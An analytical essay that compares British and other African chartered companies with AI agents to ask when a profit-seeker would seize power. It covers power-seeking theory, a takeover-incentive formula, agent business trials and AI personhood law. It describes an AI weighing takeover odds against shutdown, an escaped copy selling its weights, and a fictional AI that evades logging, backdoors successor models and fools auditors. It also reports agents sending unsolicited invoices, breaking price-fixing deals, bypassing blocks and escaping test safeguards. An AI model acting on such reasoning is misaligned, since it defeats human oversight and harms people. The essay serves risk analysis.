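Chitofiri, who studied the company's general meetings and newspapers of the time, disputes F. Verschoyle's 1900 claim that Rhodes's investors were willing to wait for their money until the company had done its duty to the empire. Shareholders at the meetings sounded much less patient. In 1904, a shareholder called Humphreys told the board that empire was a grand idea, but that "the money-making one is at the bottom of this matter." In 1910, another shareholder, Dudgeon, said investors had been content to cover the cost of government while the colony was struggling, but had expected a dividend once Southern Rhodesia began to show a surplus.

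Chitofiri concludes that investors and directors saw administration as an "unnecessary burden" that the Colonial Office had imposed on them. Clause 25 of the charter listed governing territories as one of the company's purposes, and Chitofiri doubts that the company would have governed without that clause.

There is better evidence that investors resented paying for government than that the company governed against its will. In 1895 they cheered when Rhodes described how the company had conquered its territory, which he called a valuable asset acquired on their behalf. A clause that lists government among a company's objects may also be as much a permission as a duty. Rutherford Harris, the company's secretary in South Africa, said the aim was to claim any area where a treaty with a chief had "any show of validity" and wait for development to follow. This suggests that he wanted the company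 to hold land before knowing what it was worth, presumably so that a rival wouldn't get it first.

Shareholders liked to cite the Hudson's Bay Company as an example of a profitable company, as they did at meetings in 1893 and 1912. It had given up its right to rule some twenty years before the first meeting. They were probably thinking of its dividends, not its history, but the comparison fits Chitofiri's argument well.

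Shareholders did not decide whether the company governed. When Dudgeon complained at the 1912 meeting that the board had little patience with critics, a director moved to bar him from speaking again, and two others seconded the motion.

### Why the directors kept governing

The directors' opinions are harder to find, because German bombing destroyed most of the company's archive in the Second World War. For *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy*, Rönnbäck and Broberg read 1,222 articles from the *Economist* and the *Financial Times*, published from 1910 to 1925, alongside the papers of Philip Lyttelton Gell, who sat on the board from 1899 to 1925 and led it for six of those years. Nobody knows whether anything was removed from Gell's papers before they reached the public archive, but many of the remaining memoranda are marked confidential.

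In April 1918 the board's executive committee wrote in a secret memorandum that the board had long believed the company would benefit from governing for as long as possible. Governing would free the company from "inefficient or unsympathetic government action" and ensure that nobody could subject it to "a policy of spoliation," meaning the confiscation of its property.

This contradicts Chitofiri's account of the directors, and on this point the memorandum is better evidence than their speeches, because they wrote it for one another and made the speeches at general meetings to calm people who wanted dividends. It doesn't contradict what Chitofiri found about the shareholders, who were paying for a kind of insurance that the directors thought was worth the money.

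The company governed mainly to protect its claim to land. In 1914 a correspondent of the *Economist* wrote that Jameson, then chairman, had rested his whole case on the value of some 100 million acres. Without the land, the correspondent thought, shareholders' prospects were dismal even if the government renewed the charter. So when the company lost its land case before the Privy Council in July 1918, it also lost most of its reason to govern. By October several directors hoped to be rid of the administration soon, and in 1919 the board told shareholders that it did not want to prolong its rule if the settlers were ready to govern themselves. The Cave award gave the company another reason to leave, since it could not collect the money until its rule ended. Gell probably wrote an angry 1921 draft complaining that the company was spending its shrinking capital in Rhodesia with "the certainty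 of loss."

The directors were much more careful about their property than about their powers. They feared that a settler government would target the mines and railways. One of them warned in September 1918 that the land ruling left the company's claims in Northern Rhodesia in considerable doubt. They therefore negotiated openly with the Colonial Office and secretly with South Africa, hoping that one or the other would pay them and protect what remained. The Colonial Office at first saw no case for special protection. Winston Churchill, who took over as colonial secretary, was more sympathetic, and the company won protection for the minerals of Southern Rhodesia. In 1923 the government also offered to recognize it as owner of all the minerals in Northern Rhodesia.

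In 1918, years before the company had any guarantee, several directors already wanted it to stop governing. Losing the land had changed their minds, so the guarantee probably didn't persuade them, though it settled the terms on which the company left. The history shows that a firm driven by profit will give up a country when governing no longer adds to its property and someone else undertakes to defend the property it keeps.

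### How long the guarantee lasted

The company's profitable copper years depended on British officials upholding its claims. Rönnbäck and Ngoma, whose research the African Economic History Network summarizes, compare how those claims fared in Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland (now Malawi) between 1923 and 1950. Officials knew that the company had obtained some of the underlying treaties by deception, but they upheld the claims anyway, partly to protect the mining firms. They also feared that if the public learned how much land the company had grabbed, the scandal could damage colonial rule elsewhere. A lesser reason in Nyasaland was that the company might have demanded back the taxes it had paid on land it turned out not to own. Rönnbäck and Ngoma call this regulatory capture, meaning that a government comes to serve the firm it is supposed to control.

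The protection ended when the officials left. In *Disentangling Empire and Decolonisation*, Ngoma (2024) reports that the company agreed to hand over its mineral rights four hours before Zambia's independence in 1964, for about a tenth of its own valuation. The transfer was voluntary on paper, but the company understood that an African government was unlikely to honor its claims. In *Black power vs. white capital*, Ngoma (2026) argues that a dispute over compensation can't fully explain the settlement, because the two sides also disagreed about whether colonial property rights were legitimate.

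The directors of 1918 were therefore right that a company that does not govern is at the mercy of whoever does, but they overestimated how much this would cost investors. Investors gained much more from four decades of royalties and a forced sale than they had from three decades of company government. This comparison makes the peaceful course look better than it was, since company rule had created the claims and the copper boom was partly luck. Still, it suggests that a profit-seeker protected by a friendly government has little reason to govern.

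An agent's reasons to seek power also depend on how it acquired its property. A firm with valid title can expect most governments to respect it, while a firm whose title rests on fraud needs either power of its own or officials who will ignore the fraud. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that had earned its money openly would have less cause to seek power than one that had stolen it.

### Where coercion was the business

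Leopold's Congo state is the obvious contrary case, because governing was a source of his profits rather than an expense that reduced them. His rubber fortune rested on forced labor, and without the power to coerce, he would have had to pay for the rubber like any other buyer. The Mozambique Company also depended on coercion, on a smaller scale, whereas the Royal Niger Company used its powers to keep rivals out of the river trade.

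The British South Africa Company spent more on governing than it earned from it, but that was not true of every company. Governing was profitable when the ruler could use it to take labor cheaply or exclude rivals from an existing trade, though even in the Congo the profits lasted less than twenty years. It paid badly when the ruler had to build a colony and wait for settlers to buy land.

### Whether any goal makes power worth having

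A common argument in AI safety also bears on this question. It holds that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to seek it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has written that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of this argument holds when stated precisely.

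Tarsney's agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and each path ends in a final outcome. At each point, the agent can bring about only some combinations of probabilities for those outcomes, and it has more power where that range is wider. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its goals at random from a distribution that favors no outcome over another, and assumes only that the agent is not indifferent to everything and that it maximizes its expected success.

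If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position is better in every direction, as extra money or compute might be, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even at a small risk of disaster. Survival is a special case, because a destroyed agent has only one future left, and it could usually have had that same future by staying alive and doing nothing.

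But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no general ranking of positions by power can predict choices in all such cases. In a version of his example with ten possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other position lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25 percent, leaving about 8 percent for each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome picks the first position, which guarantees success, whereas the second gives about a 92 percent chance. An agent that wants only one outcome picks the second position, where that outcome has a 25 percent chance instead of about 11 percent.

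Often, a ruler can prevent confiscation but has to spend money on soldiers and officials, while a trader keeps its capital free but accepts the risk of how the law will treat it. Which has more power depends on what they want, so the claim that agents seek power does not by itself settle whether a profit-seeker would govern.

The main exception is absolute power, or something close to it. Because it includes every other option, Tarsney thinks it would tempt most agents unless their prospects without it were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to get it. In a world of many strong parties, where nobody can hope for that much power, the argument predicts little. His model is also limited here because it treats an agent's goals as random, and we know something about the goals of a profit-seeking agent. An agent that always wants more money probably finds most outcomes poor compared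 with the best one, which would make it more willing to gamble than an agent with modest wants.

### When an attempt at power would pay

Carlsmith has since argued more specifically that, to choose to govern, an agent must be able to make and carry out long plans, and must care about results in the world over a long enough period. An assistant with five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from taking over the world if that would take longer. An agent rewarded on a single year's earnings would likewise have had no reason to found Rhodesia.

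The agent's incentives must also favor the attempt, and these depend on five things:

- how good its best peaceful alternative is;
- how much it values what power would bring;
- how averse it is to the methods, such as lying or killing;
- how likely it is to succeed;
- how bad failure would be.

Carlsmith objects that the classic arguments for AI risk assume that an AI's attempt to take over would almost certainly succeed. If an AI could take over the world without effort or risk, even a trivial motive would be enough. Nick Bostrom's example is an AI asked to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. When success is uncertain, the other considerations start to matter.

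An agent that weighs outcomes by their probability will try to take power if its chance of success exceeds (*P* + *R* − *F*) / (*G* − *F*), provided that *G* is greater than *F*. Here *P* is the value of the peaceful course, *G* is the value of holding power minus the costs of governing, *F* is the value of a failed attempt, and *R* is the agent's reluctance to use the methods involved, all measured on one scale. The numbers in the table below are invented, and *F* is zero in every row.

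| Agent's situation | *P* | *G* | *R* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure property under someone else's law | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| The same, with an aversion to force and deceit | 60 | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| The same as the first, but governing is expensive | 60 | 50 | 0 | No chance is enough |
| Humans will probably shut it down | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Humans will certainly shut it down | 0 | 100 | 0 | Any chance at all |

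The British South Africa Company after 1918 belongs in the third row. Governing had become so expensive that the directors would have been better off owning secure property without governing, even if nobody had challenged their rule. This is the best argument that a profit-seeking AI would choose not to govern, and it applies even to an AI that could easily win power.

The comparison with companies fails in the last two rows. A company that lost its charter could usually go back to trading, as four of the six African companies did. An agent that its developers switch off may have nothing to go back to, so it risks much less by making an attempt with poor odds. Its reluctance still matters, since with an aversion of 20, the agent in the last row would need a 20 percent chance of success. It is uncertain whether a real AI would value its own survival this much, since an agent might not mind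 being switched off if other copies carried on its work.

### Trade or conquest

People who expect AIs to trade with humans want to keep *P* high, which is the aim of Patel's proposal to let AIs own property. Erdil replies that AIs would gain little by seizing the rest of an economy they already dominated, which means that *G* would hardly exceed *P*. One critic of the takeover argument adds that most people share few of their deeper values with strangers, yet strangers rarely try to overpower them. If differing values were enough to cause conquest, there would have been far more of it. The same critic would not much mind AIs coming to own nearly everything, as long as they did it lawfully.

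The African record counts against that last argument. Strangers mostly leave one another alone where they are roughly equal in strength or where a government protects them. Rhodes's company had a trade agreement with the Ndebele king, who had granted the mineral rights on which its charter rested. The agreement constrained only the Ndebele, who were too weak to break it, and did not stop Jameson from going to war with their kingdom.

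A promise to respect property keeps the peace only if somebody can enforce it, and who needs the protection may change over time. While governments are stronger than AIs, an AI would be in the company's position in 1919, when the Colonial Office told the settlers that it had always recognized the company's mineral claims but that interested parties were free to challenge them. That answer would not reassure an agent worried about being shut down. If AIs became much stronger than governments, people would be closer to the position of the Ndebele, who needed protection from the company.

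Competition gives an agent another reason to seize control even if governing loses money. Tarsney points out that power need not come at anyone's expense. If friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that anyone's suggestion wins, each has complete power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power limits another's. Harris's plan to put a finger on every doubtful treaty made sense only because other Europeans might claim the same land. Several AI agents that want the same compute could face similar pressure, and each might take control of a data center or power supply that it would have rented if it had trusted the others to leave it alone.

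An agent also doesn't have to set out to govern. Carlsmith notes that a takeover could begin with AIs that want only somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival. The directors in London wanted secure title to land and gold, and for almost thirty years they believed that the safest way to keep it was to run the country themselves.

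## Whether AI agents can pay for and staff their own operations

An AI agent would have to cover its own costs before it could govern, or even trade without an owner. Shulman's scenario, in which AI copies earn the money to run more copies, depends on this, and there was little evidence either way when he described it in 2023. Since 2025, several groups have given agents real money and told them to make a profit. In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

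| Trial | Models | Starting money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | — | About a month | Loss |
| Office shops, second phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | — | Several months | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Public shop, San Francisco (2026) | Claude | $100,000 | First 4–5 months | About $40,000 or $62,000 down |
| Café, Stockholm (2026) | Gemini | Over $21,000 | First weeks | Over $16,000 down, much of it on setting up |
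| Phone app (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | $350 | 24 hours | $99.50 down |
| Seven online businesses (2026) | Seven models | $300 each | 72 hours | $360 down in all, plus $2,800 for running the models |
| Fifteen online businesses (2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models | $1,000 each (unconfirmed) | 77 hours (unconfirmed) | $18 to $503 down each |

### Shops with an agent in charge

*Project Vend* describes how the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a Claude model in charge of an office shop. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

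One customer offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also offered a 25 percent staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. After an employee pointed this out, it said it would drop discount codes, but it resumed them within days.

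Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports much better results from the second phase. Weeks with a negative margin became rare, and the business opened in New York and London. The models were newer, but Anthropic had also changed the tools so that the agent could see what it had paid for each item. The agent also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, a bureaucratic rule that Anthropic thought was among the most useful changes.

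A second agent, which Anthropic added as chief executive, helped much less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and having the same blind spots, a very small example of the drawback of staffing an operation with copies. People still had to approve every purchase, deliver the goods and stop the agents from making mistakes, such as signing a type of onion contract that a 1958 law forbids.

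The shop in San Francisco is a harder test because it has to pay rent and sell to strangers. Andon Labs opened it in April 2026, with an agent called Luna that orders goods, sets prices and schedules three employees. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months the shop had sold about $20,000 of goods and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left. Running the AI had cost about another $20,000, which Andon Labs owed to Anthropic. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report, puts the shop $62,000 down after only four months.

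The larger loss is easier to believe. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. On etailment's figures the shop spent only about $60,000, which would leave almost nothing for stock and three people's wages after rent and the AI. Alternatively, Andon Labs may pay some of the bills from elsewhere, which would make the true loss bigger than the budget shows. Either way, sales roughly covered the cost of the model and nothing else. The shop took in between 24 and 33 cents for each dollar it spent, less than the Imperial British East Africa Company did in 1892, although a new shop has opening costs that a four-year-old company should already have paid.

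Luna's mistakes were mostly due to forgetfulness and leniency. It priced a book at $48 that normally sells for $25, and it approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its own policy. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out because the company is the workers' legal employer.

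Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has an AI agent named Mona and human baristas. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that by May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left, having spent much of its money on one-time costs. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs on the first week's stock, which included 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode.

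### Starting from an empty inbox

Agents that worked entirely online did no better, even though they had no rent to pay or shelves to fill. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an OpenAI model took over a working phone app with 61 users and had a day to grow it. It improved the code competently, but bot detectors kept it from posting where it tried to advertise, and login errors shut it out of the paid advertising platforms. It eventually hired 50 testers for $99.50 and encouraged them to buy the app, so it was paying the same people it was trying to sell to. By the end, the app had five more users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the full loss at $447, which presumably includes the cost of running the model.

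The same group then told seven models to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports 2,797 emails, 11 genuine visitors and no revenue except $5 that one agent paid itself. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 hit the limits on its email accounts and switched to sending invoices, because the payment company would deliver them. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and stopped the agent after people complained. Nearly all the agents slept for most of the three-day experiment, one of them for more than 40 hours straight.

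Running the agents cost almost eight times what they spent on business. The total was $2,800 for seven agents over three days. That is about $133 a day for each agent, or nearly $49,000 a year. Luna cost about $20,000 to run for five months, or $48,000 a year. The two trials differ in almost every other way, so the match is partly luck, but both suggest that an agent in 2026 costs about as much as a modestly paid employee. These costs may drop, since the price of a given level of ability has tended to fall, though operators often spend the savings on a better model.

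The newest trial, from December 2026, had the same outcome. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen businesses that agents thought up and launched themselves, including a same-day printer of funeral programs. All of them lost money, and together they made 12 sales. The five run by OpenAI's model lost the least, $89 on average, but sold nothing. Those run by Anthropic's model made 11 of the 12 sales and lost $203 on average, so ranking by loss mostly favors agents that tried less. The starting sum and the length of the trial come from SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), whose summaries are AI-written, although the average losses it gives match Andon Labs' figures.

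Few human founders would break even in three days either, so these short trials are better evidence about how agents behave when they can't find customers than about what they might build in a year.

### A simulated year

The only year-long results come from a simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. It gives an agent $500 and a vending machine, with suppliers who may cheat, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance after a year, averaged over five runs. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored $8,018, and its later Opus 5 $11,182. The straight line Andon Labs fits to the record scores rises by $822 a month.

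These agents make money, some of them more than twenty times what they started with. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, however, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, and Astra earned about a quarter of that. If the trend continued, agents would need almost five more years to catch up, but this forecast is weak because progress may speed up or stall.

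The simulation is also easier than operating in the real world. It charges $2 a day for the machine's location, and Andon Labs reports the cost of running the model separately from the balance. The agent never has to prove that it is human. GPT-5.6 Sol made $9,619 in the simulation but could not get an advertisement online in Bottleneck Labs' trial.

Competition makes it harder for agents to pay for their own operations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of the simulation in which three models ran rival machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The failure of this illegal price-fixing agreement was good for customers, but it is also a small example of agents competing away their own margins.

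### Long tasks and self-replication

Running a business is a long task made up of many short ones. The research group METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its estimate was about an hour for Anthropic's best model in early 2025 and about five hours for the one released that November. Models released since then are too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

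Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an agent that handles its own money. Two tests from November 2026 are tougher, though this report relies on second-hand accounts of both. SemiAnalysis, a technology analysis firm, gave models realistic professional assignments with a default limit of eight hours. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12 percent and that nearly every model scored zero on finance and law. ShellBench covers everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. UA.News' *ИИ-агенты не выполнили более трети попыток повседневных задач*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. On one task about bills, the agents recommended duplicate or wrong payments 40 percent of the time.

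The UK AI Security Institute has tested more directly whether a model could support itself. It divided self-replication into steps, such as obtaining money and compute, copying the model's weights, installing them on another machine and keeping the copy running. In its 2025 tests, agents managed many of the simpler steps, including renting machines from cloud providers, but struggled to pass financial firms' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running unattended. The institute judged that the models were not yet a credible threat, though they were improving quickly. It cautioned that the tests simplify real conditions, so a model that passes a step in testing might still fail against a real bank or a competent security team.

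Agents also ran into identity checks, bot detectors and failed card payments in the business trials. An agent that reasons better might get past some of these, for example by persuading a person to help. When a website once blocked GPT-5.6 Sol, the model asked the founder of a patients' forum to post on its behalf, and he agreed.

### Who pays for the compute

The firms that build the best agents cannot yet fund themselves from what they sell. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mainly for computing. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times the revenue. Investors led by Japan's SoftBank had agreed that year to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic raised $13 billion that autumn, with revenue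 running at about $5 billion a year, and then announced plans to spend $50 billion on data centers.

Both companies' revenue has grown several times over since then, but they still raise outside money. Much of their spending goes to growth, and a laboratory that kept its present models instead of developing new ones would need far less. Still, Luna and the other agents run on models rented from firms that depend on investors. If those investors lost patience, as Rhodes's shareholders often threatened to at general meetings, agents would probably have to pay more to use the models.

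The evidence on the other side comes from businesses with a person in charge. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) reports that founders now start companies without staff or capital. Helena Gagern, who runs a venture fund in San Francisco, told the paper that she had seen companies make tens of millions within a year without raising venture capital. She also described a start-up with no employees that had a drug in animal testing. In Helsinki, two entrepreneurs who had built automated biology laboratories let an agent manage the construction of another, with a budget of about $500,000.

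These accounts come from investors and founders, and probably leave out the failures. But if they are even roughly right, people who use agents are already less limited by capital and labor. The founders still supply the idea, a name on the bank account and somebody whom customers and regulators can hold responsible. These companies are therefore evidence about agents with owners, and nobody has reported similar success for an agent on its own.

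### Work that needs hands

The Helsinki agent buys the instruments and instructs contractors, who do the building. Luna's employees unlock the shop, stock the shelves and watch for thieves. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes such businesses as having no human decision-makers. Fortune (2026) points out that this is different from having no humans.

Robots are starting to do some of this work. In November 2026 the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot had six humanoid robots run a convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours, with real customers. According to Origo's *Még sincs félnivalónk?* (2026), they completed 1,730 tasks, of which 683 were greetings. Excluding greetings, each robot averaged about seven tasks an hour. Four of the six performed adequately. The cleaning robot ran into a full trash can, left its route and ended up outside the shop, and the restocking robot could not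 keep up with sales. AgiBot sells these robots, so it had an incentive to choose a setting that suited them.

The sites AI depends on are harder to run than a convenience store. They need construction crews and electricians to build data centers, and other workers to keep power stations and transmission lines working, replace failed servers, and install and repair the machines that make chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in 2023 that it would start production in Arizona a year late because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. A lack of money did not cause the delay, and more software would not have prevented it. TSMC brought in technicians from Taiwan to help.

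An agent with money can hire such people, as the Helsinki agent does, but they can refuse or leave. That matters little to an agent that trades peacefully, but an agent that has just taken over a power grid needs the engineers to keep working.

### A rogue copy and its developer

All these trials started with small sums and the developer's permission. An AI that took power would more likely start by escaping, and some writers on AI risk have asked how far a runaway copy could get. One argument is that it would get nowhere, because its developer would have 100 to 1,000,000 times more resources. The copy would be like an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund to trade alone with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. If the ratio of the fund's money to his halved every year, he would need about 13 years to catch up. If he earned 10 percent a year and the fund earned 5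 percent, he would need nearly two centuries.

The reply is that the employee may know the fund's trading strategies, which are worth far more than his savings. An escaped model's own weights are the equivalent of those strategies. Suppose the model cost $1 trillion to train, and a monopoly on selling its services would be worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion. If competition halved the profits and a rival developer expected to win between a tenth and a half of the market, the weights would be worth between $50 billion and $750 billion to that rival, and the model could offer to sell them. A commenter objected that a second seller can cut profits by much more than half, because the sellers undercut each other until the price approaches the cost of running the software. The buyer would also be acquiring stolen property from a model that had just betrayed its last owner.

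Kokotajlo thinks counting resources is a poor way to predict who wins, and he wrote his post about the conquistadors partly to show this. The copy still inside the company might refuse to work or quietly sabotage the company's plans. The escaped copy would not have to obey laws that bind the company, and it might also win by causing a disaster that leaves both sides poor. He grants that the company might find it easier to get a government to attack the other side.

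The catch-up calculations assume that the runaway grows faster than its developer, but the agents that traded openly in business trials in 2026 mostly shrank. Agents that sent spam and unwanted invoices earned nothing by it, because email providers cut them off and recipients complained. So neither honest trade nor petty fraud would have closed a gap of even 100 to one. Selling the weights or stealing on a large scale might, but nobody has tested those, for good reason. Kokotajlo's scenario also assumes an AI far more capable than any in these trials, so their results are weak evidence about it.

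### What would show that agents had escaped

The constraint would be gone if agents could do four things, and the evidence is uneven across them.

| Result that would count | Nearest result so far |
|---|---|
| A business that pays for its rent, wages, supervision and compute over a full year | Office shops with few loss-making weeks, which relied on human help; a public shop whose sales equal its AI bill |
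| A surplus that buys more copies, which also make a profit | None; agents have reinvested successfully only in simulation |
| Money and compute under the agent's own control, obtained despite real identity checks | Parts of the process, in simplified tests |
| Machines that build, power and repair data centers without people | Four of six robots coped with a day in a convenience store |

AI agents seem closest to running a business that covers its own costs. The office shop went from losses to mostly profitable weeks within 2025, and Luna's failings are the kind that better memory and a few firm rules might fix. A shop like that could plausibly break even within a year or two. It would still be far from financing an expansion, because a surplus of a few thousand dollars a month would pay for only one or two more agents at the 2026 price.

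Physical work is much further off for AI agents. An agent that broke with humans in the near future would gradually lose its hardware, because nobody would replace servers as they failed.

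## Whether an AI could hold power without a government's backing

An AI agent that covered its own costs would still need people to let it keep its money and servers. Britain ended the Royal Niger Company's rule even though the company was profitable. A private ruler with cheap labor and plentiful capital may therefore also need a government to recognize and defend its holdings.

A charter made little difference to the people the African companies conquered. The Ndebele never agreed to Rhodes's charter and lost their kingdom anyway. Charters mattered against stronger rivals, as when Britain upheld Goldie's treaties on the Niger against French objections. An AI would likewise need at least the tolerance of anyone strong enough to seize its property and anyone whose work it could not replace.

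### The nearest thing to a charter

No government has chartered an AI agent. Agents work through smaller permissions, most of which a person or company has to obtain for them.

| What a charter gave a company | What an AI agent would use | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence apart from its owners | A company that a person registers and lets the agent run | The owner or a court |
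| The right to hold money and property | An account in the name of that person or company | The bank, or a court that freezes the account |
| The power to make binding agreements | Contracts that the agent arranges for the company | A court that declines to enforce them |
| A place to work, under a government's protection | Rented compute, or paid access to a developer's model | The data center's operator, the developer, or the government over both |
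| The right to govern a territory | Nothing comparable | Nobody, since nobody has granted it |

An AI agent's bank account is easier to take away than Goldie's charter was, since a clerk can close an account in an afternoon and ending the charter took a cabinet decision. The account is also easier to replace, because the agent can try another bank, whereas Goldie had no other Crown to apply to. Compute is harder to replace than a bank account because few firms rent out chips in the quantities a large model needs.

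An agent could also do without some of these permissions. It can hold cryptocurrency with only a secret key, although landlords and power companies mostly want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert between them usually check identities. It can also break into other people's computers. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their testing safeguards several times and hacked government websites and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staying on a machine is harder than breaking in, because an owner who notices the intruder can disconnect it.

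### What the law says about AI personhood

A legal person can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and several American states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons too. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and five more states had bills pending that June. A Kentucky legislator announced another such bill in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

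Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies to recognize AI as a legal person, and Fox News notes that it treats land, plants and bodies of water the same way. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient. According to Manning's *Ohio Bill Aims to Prohibit AI Programs from Legal Personhood* (2025), the bill would keep them from owning property, controlling assets or holding management roles.

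Other measures hold a person responsible for what an AI does. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives defines an AI system's owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates it, so a developer might still count as the owner of an agent that had escaped. Since January 2026, people in California who develop, modify or use an AI have been unable to defend themselves in court by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

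An AI agent in Utah therefore has no lawful property of its own to defend. But none of these measures would stop an agent from running a company whose human owner signed whatever it drafted.

There is an economic case for caution about personhood for AI. In an abstract reprinted in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and separate assets, much the same protection that investors in a chartered company enjoyed. Zucca worries that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. If an owner puts $1 million into one company run by an agent, and the agent does $1 million of damage, the company can pay in full. If the owner instead divides the money among a hundred such companies, the victim can collect only $10,000. The hundred agents might also share one underlying model, so a single flaw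 could lead all of them to do the same damage at once, leaving $1 million to pay for $100 million of harm. Zucca concludes that the incentives of the model's developer then matter most, and that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the cost.

The Regulatory Review's essay calls the state laws denying AIs legal personhood premature and too categorical. It also says they close the question permanently, which is an overstatement because legislatures can repeal them. A better objection follows from Dwarkesh Patel's proposal to let AIs own property so that they have a reason to keep the peace. An AI that can't lawfully own anything has less to lose by breaking the law. Personhood would give it something to lose, and the government could revoke that status, as it could a charter.

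### An agent with nobody behind it

While it is small, an AI agent acting alone can operate without a government's recognition by staying hidden, using accounts under false names and machines whose owners don't know who is renting them. Hiding stops working once the agent openly holds something valuable, such as a power grid, because governments will then want that asset back.

Every African chartered company had a state's permission, so none of them shows whether an AI could hold power without a government's backing. The closest case in the same territory is Southern Rhodesia, whose settlers declared independence in 1965. They held power for fourteen years, although no government formally recognized their state and the United Nations imposed sanctions. But they already had an army, farms and a civil service, and South Africa kept trading with them and sent police to help fight the guerrillas.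 Until 1974 Portugal, which ruled neighboring Mozambique, also helped them evade the sanctions.

This suggests that practical help matters more than formal recognition, and that one or two governments may be able to provide enough of it. An AI agent might similarly look for a single government willing to shelter it, perhaps because the agent was useful against that government's enemies. It would then no longer be acting alone, and its protector could make demands or withdraw its support.

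### A company that takes over its protector

An AI could instead work from the start through a company or political faction that has a state's protection, as the chartered companies had. The most detailed story of this kind is *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows the head of OpenBrain, a fictional AI developer, who fears in July 2027 that the government will push him aside.

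He has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He uses a hunt for spies as a pretext to get the AI the permissions it needs and to disable the systems that would detect it. The AI then corrupts the training of the company's next models so that they appear to follow the published rules but secretly serve him, and each generation passes this loyalty to the next.

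The president sets up an oversight committee, and the chief executive loses his special access, but the committee takes advice from an AI that is loyal to him. In early 2028 the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to give rival developers' compute to OpenBrain. Suspicious rival chief executives use their own weaker AIs to audit OpenBrain's, but it fools them. It goes on to run factories, shape what people see on social media and plant hidden flaws in the software of autonomous weapons. A friend of the chief executive wins the presidential election that year, and the chief executive rules from behind the president, as the shoguns ruled behind Japan's emperors.

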